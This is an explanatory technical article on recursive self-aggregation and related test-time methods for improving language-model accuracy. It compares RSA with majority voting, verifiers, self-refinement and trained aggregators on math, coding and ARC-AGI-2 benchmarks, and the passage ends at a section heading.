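# Recursive self-aggregation of language-model answers as an alternative to external verification

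## Sampling many answers and the problem of choosing among them

Recursive self-aggregation (RSA) is a procedure for getting more accurate answers from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without changing the model. The model first writes many solutions to one problem. It then reads small groups of those solutions, writes a new and ideally better solution from each group, and repeats the process. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the procedure. RSA is a form of test-time scaling, which uses extra computation when the model answers a question rather than during training.

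Many of these techniques rely on an outside check, such as program tests or a second model trained to score solutions, but RSA does not. Researchers disagree about how far a model can get without such a check, and most of the evidence comes from small, freely downloadable models tested on competition mathematics and programming exercises.

### Why one model gives many answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate rule picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token, so it produces much the same text on every run. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. A different token early in a solution can lead to a different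 method and a different answer.

This matters most on reasoning problems, where the model writes a chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps leading to its final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*: three cars are in a parking lot and two more arrive, so the model writes that there are three already, that three and two make five, and that the answer is 5. Contest problems need far longer chains, and an error in any step can make all the later ones wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that the models of the time could not correct such errors after writing them. Newer "reasoning" models do backtrack and check their work within a chain, but they still reach different answers on different runs.

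One complete sampled solution, reasoning and final answer together, is a *candidate*.

### Pass@1, Pass@N and the distance between them

Two numbers describe how well a model does when it can try more than once. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer returned by a method is correct. Pass@N, also called coverage, is the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct. Suppose the model solves a given problem with probability p on each try and the tries are independent. All N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

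$$\text{Pass@}N = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If p = 0.2 and N = 16, the chance that all sixteen candidates are wrong is 0.8^16, or about 0.028, so coverage is about 97%. But a candidate picked at random is correct only 20% of the time. Every method discussed below is an attempt to close part of this 77-point gap.

The formula holds for one problem at a time and is badly misleading if p is an average over a whole benchmark. If a model always solves two problems out of ten and never solves the other eight, its average is also 20%, but no number of samples will raise its coverage above 20%. Real benchmarks fall between this case and one where p is the same for every problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled a model up to 250 times on each of a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of them with one try and 56% with 250. If p had been 0.159 for every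 bug, coverage after 250 tries would have been practically 100%. On the bugs that remained unfixed, the model's chance per try was tiny or zero, and a better way of choosing among its answers would not have helped because none of them was correct.

Estimating coverage from data takes some care too. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warned that putting a measured success rate into the formula gives results that are too low on average. It is easy to see why: on a problem with p = 0.2, five tries all fail about a third of the time, and the formula then predicts zero coverage for any N. The standard remedy is to generate n candidates, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k of them, picked without replacement, include at least one success:

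$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Coverage can also overstate a model's ability. On a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program that guessed at random would have coverage of 1.6% with 16 guesses and 63% with 1,000. This is a minor problem for the pool sizes common in work on aggregation, but a real one for studies with thousands of samples per problem.

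### From many candidates to one answer

Majority voting returns the final answer that occurs most often. If five candidates end in 12, 18, 18, 7 and 18, the method returns 18 and ignores the reasoning. Wang and colleagues justify this by hypothesizing that correct chains of thought tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. Voting adds almost no computation beyond generating the samples. It requires answers that can be compared automatically, which rules out essays and, for practical purposes, computer programs, and it fails when the model's most frequent answer is wrong.

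Best-of-N samples N candidate answers and returns the one a verifier scores highest. An external verifier judges answers from outside the generating model. It may be a mechanical check, such as program tests or a proof checker, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to score solutions. Cobbe's team built an early learned verifier by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, labelling each by whether its final answer was right, and training a separate model to predict the label. Some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so some labels are wrong, which is one reason learned verifiers are imperfect. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, distinguish reward models that score a whole solution from those that score each step, and also describe a hybrid that weights each candidate's vote by its score.

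In self-verification, a model judges its own candidate answers, either one at a time (pointwise) or two at a time (pairwise). Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, used the pairwise form when they tested models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and then judged a knockout tournament among them. Self-verification assumes that judging a solution is easier than producing one, and researchers disagree about that. Venkatraman and colleagues cite work showing that models judge solutions more reliably than they write them. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, argue that ordinary training gives models plenty of practice at writing but little at telling good answers from bad, so methods built on self-judgement rely on a weak skill.

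Self-refinement revises a single answer. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and rewrites the draft using that feedback. It repeats the feedback and rewriting until a stopping rule applies or it reaches a limit, which was four rounds in the experiments. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt so that the model can refer to its past mistakes. The model is never given an independent attempt at the problem, so if the first draft took a wrong approach, any better idea has to come from the feedback step.

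Aggregation means giving the model the problem and several candidate solutions and prompting it to write a new, better one. Li and Feng's team do this once. For programming tasks, they list the earlier attempts in the prompt as reference solutions and tell the model to review them and then write its own function. They never ask it which attempt is best. In their example, a word problem about wolves and cougars, two of the three candidates were wrong, so a vote would at best have ended in a tie. The aggregated solution was still correct, and it took a shorter route than the one correct candidate.

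Selection methods such as voting and best-of-N can only return an answer that is already in the pool, so their accuracy cannot exceed coverage, measured as Pass@N. Aggregation can in principle exceed it, because the model writes a new answer and can use correct intermediate steps from candidates whose final answers are wrong. It could therefore assemble a right solution from a pool that contains no right answer, though how often this happens has to be measured.

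### Parallel and sequential computation

Voting and best-of-N can generate their N candidates in parallel because the candidates do not depend on each other. With enough hardware, the user waits about as long as for one candidate. Self-refinement is sequential, since each rewrite has to wait for the one before. A chain of sixteen rewrites therefore takes many times longer than sixteen parallel samples, but each rewrite can build on earlier work, unlike a parallel sample. A long chain of thought is also sequential computation, within a single answer.

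One-step aggregation samples answers in parallel, then combines them in a single sequential step. Recursive self-aggregation (RSA) runs many aggregations in parallel in each of several successive rounds.

Comparisons between such methods depend on what is held equal. Li and colleagues allowed every method four calls to the model, so voting used four candidates, while their own method used three candidates and one aggregation. This rule is reasonable, but it doesn't account for prompt length. Generating a fourth solution from a prompt that contains three full solutions takes more compute than generating one from the problem alone.

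### A short history

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published 8,500 grade-school word problems under the name GSM8K and found that a trained verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Majority voting followed in 2022 under the name "self-consistency". With 40 samples per problem, it raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The models used in this work are long obsolete.

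Self-Refine, published in 2023, uses feedback to rewrite an answer instead of choosing among several. Its gains were large on tasks such as dialogue but close to zero in mathematics, where GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small gain in mathematics to the feedback step, which did not reliably detect errors in solutions.

A year later, in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the rewriting model several drafts instead of one. They stacked language models in layers, and each model read all the answers from the layer before. Most of their experiments mixed different models, but one variant sampled the same model repeatedly. With six drafts, that variant scored 56.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades, compared with 61.3% when the drafts came from six different models.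 Drafts from different models evidently worked better because they were more varied.

The next step was to have a single model merge its own drafts. Li, Wang and colleagues trained small models to do this in *From Drafts to Answers* (January 2025). A version that used only prompting followed in March, and recursive self-aggregation (RSA) came later that year.

### The benchmarks

Four sets of problems recur in the evidence. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. It has two papers a year, each with 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is harder, and its answers can be fractions or other expressions. The 2025 editions, AIME-2025 and HMMT-2025, contain 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

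A test of 30 problems gives a very coarse measure of accuracy. Balunovic and colleagues run each model four times per problem and estimate the uncertainty from the resulting 120 answers. For a model that scores near 50%, their formula gives a 95% interval of about nine points either way. Two methods tested on the same problems with the same model share some of that noise, but a difference of one or two problems is still weak evidence that one method is better.

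LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems. Its maintainers keep adding new ones so that models are less likely to have been trained on them (*LiveCodeBench*, 2024). Hidden tests grade each program. Venkatraman's team used a version with 1,055 problems, which makes small differences in scores much easier to trust than on the mathematics contests.

*SWE-bench* (2023) tests whether models can repair real software, using 2,294 problems drawn from bug reports and feature requests in 12 popular Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the report and has to produce a patch. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a patch counts as successful if it applies cleanly and passes the associated tests, in particular those that failed before the original developers' fix and passed after it. The best model of 2023 solved 1.96% of the problems.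 Later variants include SWE-bench Verified, with more reliable problems, and SWE-bench Pro, with longer and harder ones.

On both programming benchmarks, the meaning of a score depends on whether the tests only grade the final answer or also help choose it. The 56% that Brown and colleagues reported is coverage, which counts a bug as fixed if any of 250 patches passed the grading tests. SWE-bench takes those tests from a fix that somebody has already written, so a programmer with a new bug doesn't have them. A method that selects patches without the grading tests is solving a harder problem, and its score should be compared with Pass@1.

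Mathematics contests are now too easy for the strongest models. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 97% on the 2026 editions of both AIME and HMMT. They consider such contests useful now mainly for smaller models and for measuring the effect of new methods, which is how research on aggregation uses them. Most of the RSA experiments use a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which scores 44% on AIME-2025 and 27% on HMMT-2025 with a single answer, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

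## The case for combining answers repeatedly with no verifier

A wrong solution to a contest problem often contains much correct work. The model may set up the right equations, prove a useful intermediate result and then make an arithmetic error. Voting and best-of-N discard this work whenever they reject a candidate, and self-refinement can reuse it from only one draft. Venkatraman and colleagues designed RSA to collect correct steps from several candidates, including wrong ones.

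They also argue that a model can judge solutions without scoring them, which they call implicit verification. When the model reads four solutions that disagree and writes a fifth, it has to choose which line of reasoning to follow where the solutions split. Implicit verification doesn't depend on a short final answer, so RSA also works on proofs and programs.

One aggregation can still miss an error or copy it, so RSA repeats the process. Venkatraman and colleagues compare RSA to an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of solutions, recombines them and lets the better ones multiply. Such algorithms normally rely on a fitness function, an outside score that determines which solutions multiply, but RSA has none. Whatever the model tends to copy will spread, so the whole case for RSA depends on the model copying correct reasoning more often than incorrect reasoning.

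### The procedure

1. Sample N candidates from the model, which sees only the problem. These form the first pool.
2. Draw N random subsets of the pool, each containing K different candidates. One candidate can appear in several subsets.
3. For each subset, give the model the problem and the K candidates and have it write one new solution. The N new solutions replace the old pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T pools.
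5. Return a random member of the last pool.

If x is the problem, p the model and S_i^(t) the i-th subset of pool t, then step 3 draws each new solution τ from

$$\tau_i^{(t+1)} \sim p\left(\,\cdot \mid x, S_i^{(t)}\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

A majority vote over the last pool would also work in step 5. Venkatraman and colleagues always pick an answer at random, so that the result can't be attributed to a selection step.

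The aggregation prompt is only a few sentences long. It includes a warning that some candidates may be wrong and an instruction to "aggregate the useful ideas and produce a single, high-quality solution". If candidates disagree, the model should choose the correct path, and if all are wrong, it should try a different strategy. The researchers deliberately did little to tune this wording.

They use T less consistently. In their algorithm, T is the number of pools, so T = 10 means one round of fresh solutions followed by nine rounds of aggregation. Their results table, however, labels a single aggregation "T = 1". From here on, T is the number of pools, so a single aggregation is T = 2. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which reruns RSA with five pools of 12 candidates, also uses T this way.

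With N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, the model writes 160 solutions. Each of the 144 aggregation prompts contains four full solutions, so the model also reads 576. *Squeeze Evolve* (Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) puts RSA's token use at 500 to 700 times that of a single answer, which roughly matches this count if reading is included. Reading a token takes less time than writing one, because a model can process a prompt in parallel, but it still uses compute.

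### Why the pool is larger than K

Venkatraman and colleagues gave the model at most four solutions at a time (K = 4) in their main experiments because longer prompts made it perform worse. Repeated aggregation over a pool of 16 gets around this limit. After one round, a solution can draw on four members of the first pool, and after two it can draw on all sixteen. The chance that a given candidate is left out of all 16 subsets in a round is (1 − 4/16)^16, or about 1%.

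The random subsets also keep the candidates varied. If N equalled K, every aggregation prompt in a round would contain the same solutions. A larger N makes the prompts differ and makes a rare good idea more likely to be in the initial pool.

Whether that idea spreads depends on how often the model writes a correct solution when one of the candidates it sees is correct. Suppose exactly one of the 16 candidates is correct. Each subset of four contains it with probability 1/4, so on average four of the next 16 aggregations will include it. Let q be the fraction of those four in which the model writes a correct solution, and assume that it never does so from four wrong candidates. The next pool then has 4q correct members on average. The correct answer tends to become more common if q is above 1/4 and to die out if q is below it. For subsets of size K, the threshold is 1/K.

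A model that copied one of its K candidates at random would be exactly at that threshold, so RSA needs a model whose judgement is better than chance, though it doesn't have to be right most of the time. A vote would lose a lone correct answer as soon as two wrong ones agreed.

Setting K = 1 turns RSA into self-refinement. The model is then given one candidate at a time to improve, so the final answer comes from repeatedly rewriting a single solution. In Venkatraman and colleagues' tests, going from K = 1 to K = 2 helped more than any later increase in K.

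### The divisors of 9!

Venkatraman and colleagues illustrate aggregation with the problem of finding the sum of the positive divisors of 9! that end in 1. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 the problem and four candidate solutions, and the model wrote a fifth.

The new solution begins by multiplying out 9!, in wording close to candidate 1, and then finds the prime factors:

$$9! = 362{,}880 = 2^7 \times 3^4 \times 5 \times 7.$$

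It does this with Legendre's formula, which only candidate 2 had named. The formula gives the exponent of a prime p in n! as ⌊n/p⌋ + ⌊n/p²⌋ + ⌊n/p³⌋ and so on, so for p = 2 the exponent is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

The number 9! has 8 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 160 divisors, but most can be ruled out without checking each one. Every candidate had ruled out multiples of 5, which end in 0 or 5. Only candidate 4 had also correctly ruled out even numbers, which cannot end in 1. Together, these two facts leave ten divisors of the form 3^b × 7^c, where b runs from 0 to 4 and c is 0 or 1. They are 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 7, 21, 63, 189 and 567. The model put them in a table, which no candidate had done (candidate 1 had sorted all the combinations into six cases). The ones ending in 1 are 1, 21 and 81, which sum to 103, the correct answer.

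This example shows clearly how recombination works, but it is weak evidence that recombination helps. The problem is easy, and candidate 4 already contained both key observations. It initially omitted the factor 7 but then corrected the mistake, so it could well have reached 103 without aggregation. Venkatraman and colleagues don't give the candidates' final answers, so we can't tell from the example whether aggregation corrected any wrong ones.

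Maheswaran's team measured how the accuracy of aggregation depends on how many of the four candidate answers are correct. On AIME-2025, Qwen3 models never reached the right answer when all four candidates were wrong, and always did when all four were right. On HMMT-2025, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models reached the right answer 3–9% of the time when all four were wrong and 99% of the time when all four were right.

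*MatryoshkaThinking* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with very different results for strong models. Given only wrong candidates, GPT-OSS-120B was right 84.61% of the time, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was right 7.69% of the time. The percentages reported for this test are all multiples of one thirteenth, so it probably covered only 13 problems. GPT-OSS-120B also solves about 90% of AIME-2025 at the first attempt, so it may have solved the problems from scratch without using the wrong candidates.

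When all the candidate solutions are wrong, a small model can seldom combine their correct steps into a correct answer. Most of RSA's gain with small models probably comes from spreading correct answers already in the pool, including those too rare to win a vote.

### Results on a small model

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. It covered the two mathematics contests, LiveCodeBench, two sets of 100 puzzles from the problem generator Reasoning Gym, and 1,000 graduate-level multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA. Scores are Pass@1 percentages averaged over four runs, except on SuperGPQA, which had one run.

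| Method | AIME-2025 | HMMT-2025 | LiveCodeBench | Puzzles: games | Puzzles: patterns | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 43.91 | 27.17 | 49.63 | 53.88 | 42.31 | 41.85 |
| Self-verification, 160 candidates | 48.23 | 32.76 | 50.90 | 56.41 | 45.11 | 46.18 |
| Self-refinement, 10 steps | 53.33 | 39.17 | 51.40 | 65.50 | 49.17 | 43.5 |
| Majority voting, 160 candidates | 68.33 | 35.00 | – | 65.15 | 46.07 | **48.2** |
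| One aggregation (T = 2) | 56.51 | 36.15 | 51.94 | 65.21 | 48.63 | 45.91 |
| RSA (T = 10) | **73.18** | **47.55** | **56.72** | **68.98** | **51.96** | 47.39 |

RSA's lead over voting on AIME-2025 is about one and a half problems out of 30, which is small given the noise. On HMMT-2025 the lead is nearly four problems. Voting adds only eight points there, presumably because the correct answer is less often the most common one. The most convincing result is on LiveCodeBench, where RSA beats the next-best method by almost five points on 1,055 problems. That is about 50 more programs that pass every test, and RSA's score varied by only 0.65 points between runs.

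Voting beats RSA on SuperGPQA, by 48.2 to 47.39. Venkatraman and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, which suits voting. The gap is eight questions out of 1,000 in a single run, so it is safer to treat the two methods as tied. Even then, RSA gains nothing over voting from having the model read its earlier answers. These questions depend heavily on recalling facts, and comparing a model's own guesses is unlikely to supply a fact the model lacks.

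The self-verification row supports the argument about implicit judgement. In that test, the model judged 160 candidates one at a time and returned a random one from those it accepted. It scored 48.23% on AIME-2025, barely above the score for a single answer, while voting over the same number of candidates scored 68.33%. So this model is bad at identifying which of its solutions are right, yet it can still make use of them when it rewrites. The comparison is slightly unfair to self-verification, though, because a vote among the accepted candidates would probably have done better than a random pick.

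Venkatraman and colleagues also found gains with four other open models, three of them reasoning models that already write long chains of thought. They point out that RSA brings the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model level with DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, much larger reasoning models from early 2025. In that comparison, the small model is called 160 times and the large models once each.

### The missing baselines

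The researchers compared RSA only with methods that need no extra training and no external verifier. This is a fair test of whether RSA is the best way for a model to use its own answers without extra training. The comparison doesn't show whether RSA can replace a verifier, because the table doesn't include best-of-N with a reward model or choosing programs by running them on sample tests.

The one-aggregation baseline also uses far fewer calls than RSA: five (four candidates and one aggregation) against 160. Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that one prompt cannot hold many more candidates, and that getting past this limit is a main advantage of repeating the process. The limit does apply to a single prompt, but one round of aggregation could still use 160 calls by sampling 128 candidates, splitting them into 32 groups of four, aggregating each group once and taking a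 majority vote over the 32 results. Self-refinement used only ten calls and could likewise have been run as 16 separate chains with a vote at the end.

Without such rows, the 17-point gap on AIME-2025 between one aggregation and RSA mixes the effects of repetition and of having more samples. This objection is weaker on LiveCodeBench because programs are hard to vote on, so there is no equally simple way to turn extra samples into a better answer.

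Even the two baselines that got 160 candidates matched RSA in the number of calls, not tokens. RSA's prompts include 576 solutions, which a vote does not require.

### ARC-AGI-2

The 2026 revision of the paper added a test on a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The test used the 120 public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. With the same N, K and T as before, RSA raised the model's score from 37.78% to 59.31%. This beat the score of Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower reasoning system, at about a tenth of the cost. The gain is more notable because RSA is supposed to work by reusing detailed steps, and here the aggregation prompts contained only summaries of the reasoning, since Google doesn't reveal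 Gemini's full chain of thought.

The RSA team's later blog post, *Pushing the Frontiers of Self‑Aggregation*, reports 87% on the same set with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using three steps and no tools. The post also reports gains on tasks closer to research. On 40 questions drawn from recent mathematics preprints, RSA raised the small Qwen model's score from 20% to 31%. For QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write olympiad proofs, RSA was the best of the tested procedures when tokens were unlimited. RSA is most attractive for proof writing, because proofs cannot be put to a vote and are slow to check. The team concedes that RSA uses substantially more compute.

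ARC-AGI-2 also allows a rough comparison with methods that use an outside check. If a model writes its rule as a program, a computer can run the program on the example grids, and a program that fails to reproduce them is certainly wrong. Imbue (2026) raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 34.0% to 61.4% with a code-based evolutionary method, at $2.42 per task. Symbolica (2026) reached 85.28% with Opus 4.6 and code execution, at $6.94 per task. Both scores are within about two points of RSA's with the same model, so on this benchmark repeated aggregation does about as well as running code.

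Plain RSA can cost much more than Imbue's system. Maheswaran and colleagues report that, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain RSA scores 93.3% at $28.85 per task and Imbue's system scores 95.1% at $8.71. Their own variant, Squeeze Evolve, keeps RSA's structure but calls the model only when the candidates in a group disagree, and settles the other groups by a vote. With the same model, it scored 97.5% at $7.74 per task without running any code. Much of RSA's cost evidently comes from rewriting answers that already agree.

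The same team tested Squeeze Evolve on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, a problem where verifier-based methods are strong. It scored 2.635896, against 2.635862 for AlphaEvolve, a Google system that scores every program it tries. During the search, Squeeze Evolve used the models' confidence in their own text instead of the true score. But the researchers reported the best of 128 final candidates, and finding it requires a scorer, so the result is closer to coverage than to Pass@1. Squeeze Evolve also differed from plain RSA by using two models and keeping old candidates in the pool.

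ARC-AGI-2 has since become much less of a challenge. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden tasks of this year's competition and that the winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard. Its independent agents write and test programs, and a refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the outputs. The system combines an outside check with a step much like aggregation, and Frieder credits its score to many components together.

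### A shared summary instead of random subsets

Methods closely related to RSA also reuse a model's own answers. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar et al., 2025) introduced Parallel-Distill-Refine (PDR) within days of RSA. (The lead author, Lovish Madaan, is not the Madaan of *Self-Refine*.) In each round, the model writes several drafts in parallel and condenses them into a summary with a fixed maximum length, which records agreements, contradictions, intermediate results and open questions. The next round's drafts start from only the problem and this summary. The last round produces a single draft, which is the answer.

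The main aim is to save time. Madaan's team counts both the total tokens the model processes and the tokens on the path to the final answer, which determine how long the user waits. On AIME 2024, PDR scored 90.6% with 172,000 tokens on that path, while rewriting one solution 17 times scored 90.4% with 442,000. Both methods used the same total number of tokens. In another comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9% with one long chain of thought, 81.5% with sequential rewriting and 86.7% with PDR.

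Venkatraman and colleagues see PDR's shared summary as its key difference from RSA. Every new PDR draft starts from that summary, so a mistake in it reaches all of them. RSA's 16 prompts contain different candidate solutions, so a mistake in one solution reaches only the aggregations that read it.

But Madaan's team also tried a version of PDR without the shared summary, in which each new draft received two random drafts from the previous round. This version, which is nearly RSA with K = 2, did worse. At the largest thinking budget on AIME-2025, the shared summary scored 83.54% with o3-mini and 87.71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 72.08% and 79.58% for random drafts. On AIME 2024, Gemini's scores were almost the same either way. These runs had few rounds and a shrinking number of drafts (16, then 8, then 4), so good ideas had little time to spread through random pairs. Over a short run,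 a summary that covers every draft looks like the better choice, and any advantage from RSA's variety would have to appear over more rounds.

Madaan and colleagues also tested what happens when the models receive only incorrect drafts. Accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models received only correct drafts, accuracy rose above its level with random drafts. Both models therefore relied considerably on the drafts they read, whether right or wrong. They do verify drafts implicitly, but imperfectly, and how well they do it depends on the model.

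### Adding an explicit filter

MatryoshkaThinking, from Chen's team at Baidu, has the model filter out bad candidates itself. The model writes 32 candidates, judges each one, and adds those it accepts to a shared set. It then writes 32 new solutions, each based on the whole accepted set, judges them, and adds the ones that pass. After two such loops, it writes the final answer from everything it has accepted. Unlike RSA, the method never discards an accepted candidate.

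With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME-2025, MatryoshkaThinking scored 99.79% and RSA 98.02%, compared with 89.89% for a single answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that the filter explains MatryoshkaThinking's advantage over RSA. But that advantage is only 1.77 points, or about half a problem, and MatryoshkaThinking used 42 million tokens while RSA used 23 million. They also had RSA combine only two solutions at a time (K = 2), because more full solutions would not fit in the prompt, whereas their own method removed the long reasoning before combining solutions. A fairer test would have given RSA the same shortened solutions and a larger K.

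The test of the separate parts is more informative. A single round of aggregation with no filter and no loop raised the score from 89.89% to 96.45%. Adding the filter raised it to 98.64%, and the loop added the last 1.15 points. Aggregation produced most of the gain, though repetition had little room to improve a score already so close to 100%.

Repetition seems to matter more for weaker models. Chen's team also ran MatryoshkaThinking on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and raised its AIME-2025 accuracy by 18 points, from 37.29% to 55.31%. RSA with ten pools and no filter raised the same model's score by 29 points. The comparison is loose because the starting scores and sampling settings differ. Still, it fits the poor self-verification score in Venkatraman and colleagues' table, since a model that cannot reliably tell its good solutions from its bad ones gains little from filtering them.

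## The case for training models to combine answers

RSA requires a model to combine several candidate solutions, which it has probably never practised. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards the model for solutions that reach the right final answer, making them more likely. The prompt contains only the problem, so training never rewards the model for making good use of other candidates. Several research groups therefore treat aggregation as a skill that a model has to learn, and have trained small models to do it.

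### Training on problems alone can hurt RSA

Venkatraman and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 300 steps each. The training set had 16,000 mathematics problems and 2,048 puzzles of each of six kinds the model was bad at, such as Sokoban and the Tower of Hanoi. One copy's prompts contained only the problem or puzzle, while half of the other's also contained four candidate solutions in exactly the format RSA uses.

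Both copies learned to maximize their expected reward. The first earned it for solving a problem from scratch. On the prompts with candidates, the second earned it for writing a correct solution after reading them:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\; S\sim p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,S)}\left[r(\tau,y)\right]\right].$$

Here x is a problem from the training set D, y its correct answer, S the four candidates, τ the new solution and r its reward. Deleting S gives the ordinary objective. The candidates come from p_ref, the model as it was before training, so they don't improve when the aggregator improves.

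The researchers then ran RSA with each copy and with the untrained model on five benchmarks. The copy trained on problems alone did worse than the untrained model on four of them. The copy that had also practised aggregation beat the other copy on all five and the untrained model on all but AIME-2025. It gained a lot on LiveCodeBench even though its training included no programming. These results suggest that a developer who chose between models by their Pass@1 could pick the wrong one for RSA.

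Venkatraman and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between training and use. In their account, the more a model specializes in problems given without candidate answers, the less familiar aggregation prompts become. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may make a model's solutions more alike, which would leave RSA with less to recombine. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed only the training prompts and measured only final accuracy.

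The damage may not be general either. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer knowledge-heavy questions. The model's advantage on unfamiliar kinds of questions persisted as the number of parallel attempts rose from 5 to 20.

### AggLM and the minority answer

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model only to aggregate, so that it could recover correct answers that a vote would miss. The model, AggLM, started as Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model. For each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, the original model wrote 128 solutions, which the researchers split into 16 sets of eight. AggLM read one set at a time, wrote a new solution, and earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise.

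The choice of training sets affected how much the model improved. Zhao and colleagues call a set of answers hard if its most common answer is wrong, and easy if it is right. Most sets are easy, so a model can get plenty of reward by copying the most common answer. With only hard sets, the model seldom gets any reward and has little to learn from. The team chose one easy set for every two hard ones. This mixture gave 50.0% on AIME-2025, compared with 46.1% with only hard sets, 46.7% with every easy set kept, and 44.9% without training. Much smaller shares of easy sets worked almost as well.

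The table gives results for eight candidates from Qwen3-1.7B, as percentages.

| Method | AIME-2025 | HMMT-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| Best-of-8, 72-billion-parameter reward model | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Majority voting | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Aggregation by the untrained model | 44.9 | 27.9 |
| AggLM | 50.0 | 32.1 |
| Coverage (Pass@8) | 61.4 | 44.3 |

Without training, a single aggregation was about as good as a vote. Training added four to five points, but AggLM still scored more than ten points below coverage. Each figure averages 64 aggregated answers per problem, so sampling luck matters less than usual, though each contest has few problems.

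AggLM also worked on solutions from Qwen3-8B, a model much better at mathematics than AggLM itself. It scored 60.7% on HMMT-2025, compared with 56.4% for voting, but beat voting by only one point on AIME-2025. Its advantage was largest when the eight candidates disagreed most, and the two methods did about equally well when most candidates agreed.

To test whether AggLM had only become better at mathematics, Zhao and colleagues trained the original model to solve the same problems without any candidate answers. Its single-answer score rose by an average of 1.5 points over four contests, while training the aggregator added about 5. This supports their view that AggLM learned something specific to aggregation, but the pattern did not hold on every contest. On HMMT-2024, training in solving added 4.7 points and training in aggregation added 3.8. Having the retrained solver aggregate answers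 would have been a more direct control.

A single model can learn both to solve problems and to aggregate answers. One model trained on both tasks, with a different prompt for each, scored 49.4% as an aggregator on AIME-2025, almost as much as a model trained only to aggregate. Aggregating also takes fairly little compute once the candidates exist. AggLM wrote about 3,200 tokens per answer on AIME-2025, compared with about 10,600 for the solver.

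### PaCoRe: many attempts, short conclusions

AggLM aggregates once, while PaCoRe (Parallel Coordinated Reasoning) trains a model to do several rounds of parallel work. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (*PaCoRe*, 2026), most of them at the Chinese company StepFun, designed it to get around the limit on how much text a model can handle at once.

In the first round, the model makes many independent attempts at the problem. PaCoRe keeps only the conclusion of each attempt, the short write-up that a reasoning model produces when it has finished thinking. Every attempt in the next round starts from the problem and all these conclusions. The last round has one attempt, and its conclusion is the answer. The largest configuration makes 32 attempts, then 4, then 1.

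PaCoRe doesn't need RSA's random subsets because its conclusions are short enough to fit in one prompt. Full attempts on HMMT-2025 are about 48,000 tokens each, so 32 of them would take up about 1.5 million tokens, more than ten times the 131,072-token limit set by Hu and colleagues. When they passed on the full reasoning anyway, accuracy fell as they used more computation, whereas it kept rising when they passed on only the conclusions. PaCoRe's training used conclusions, which probably put the full reasoning at a further disadvantage in this test.

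#### Making the majority unreliable

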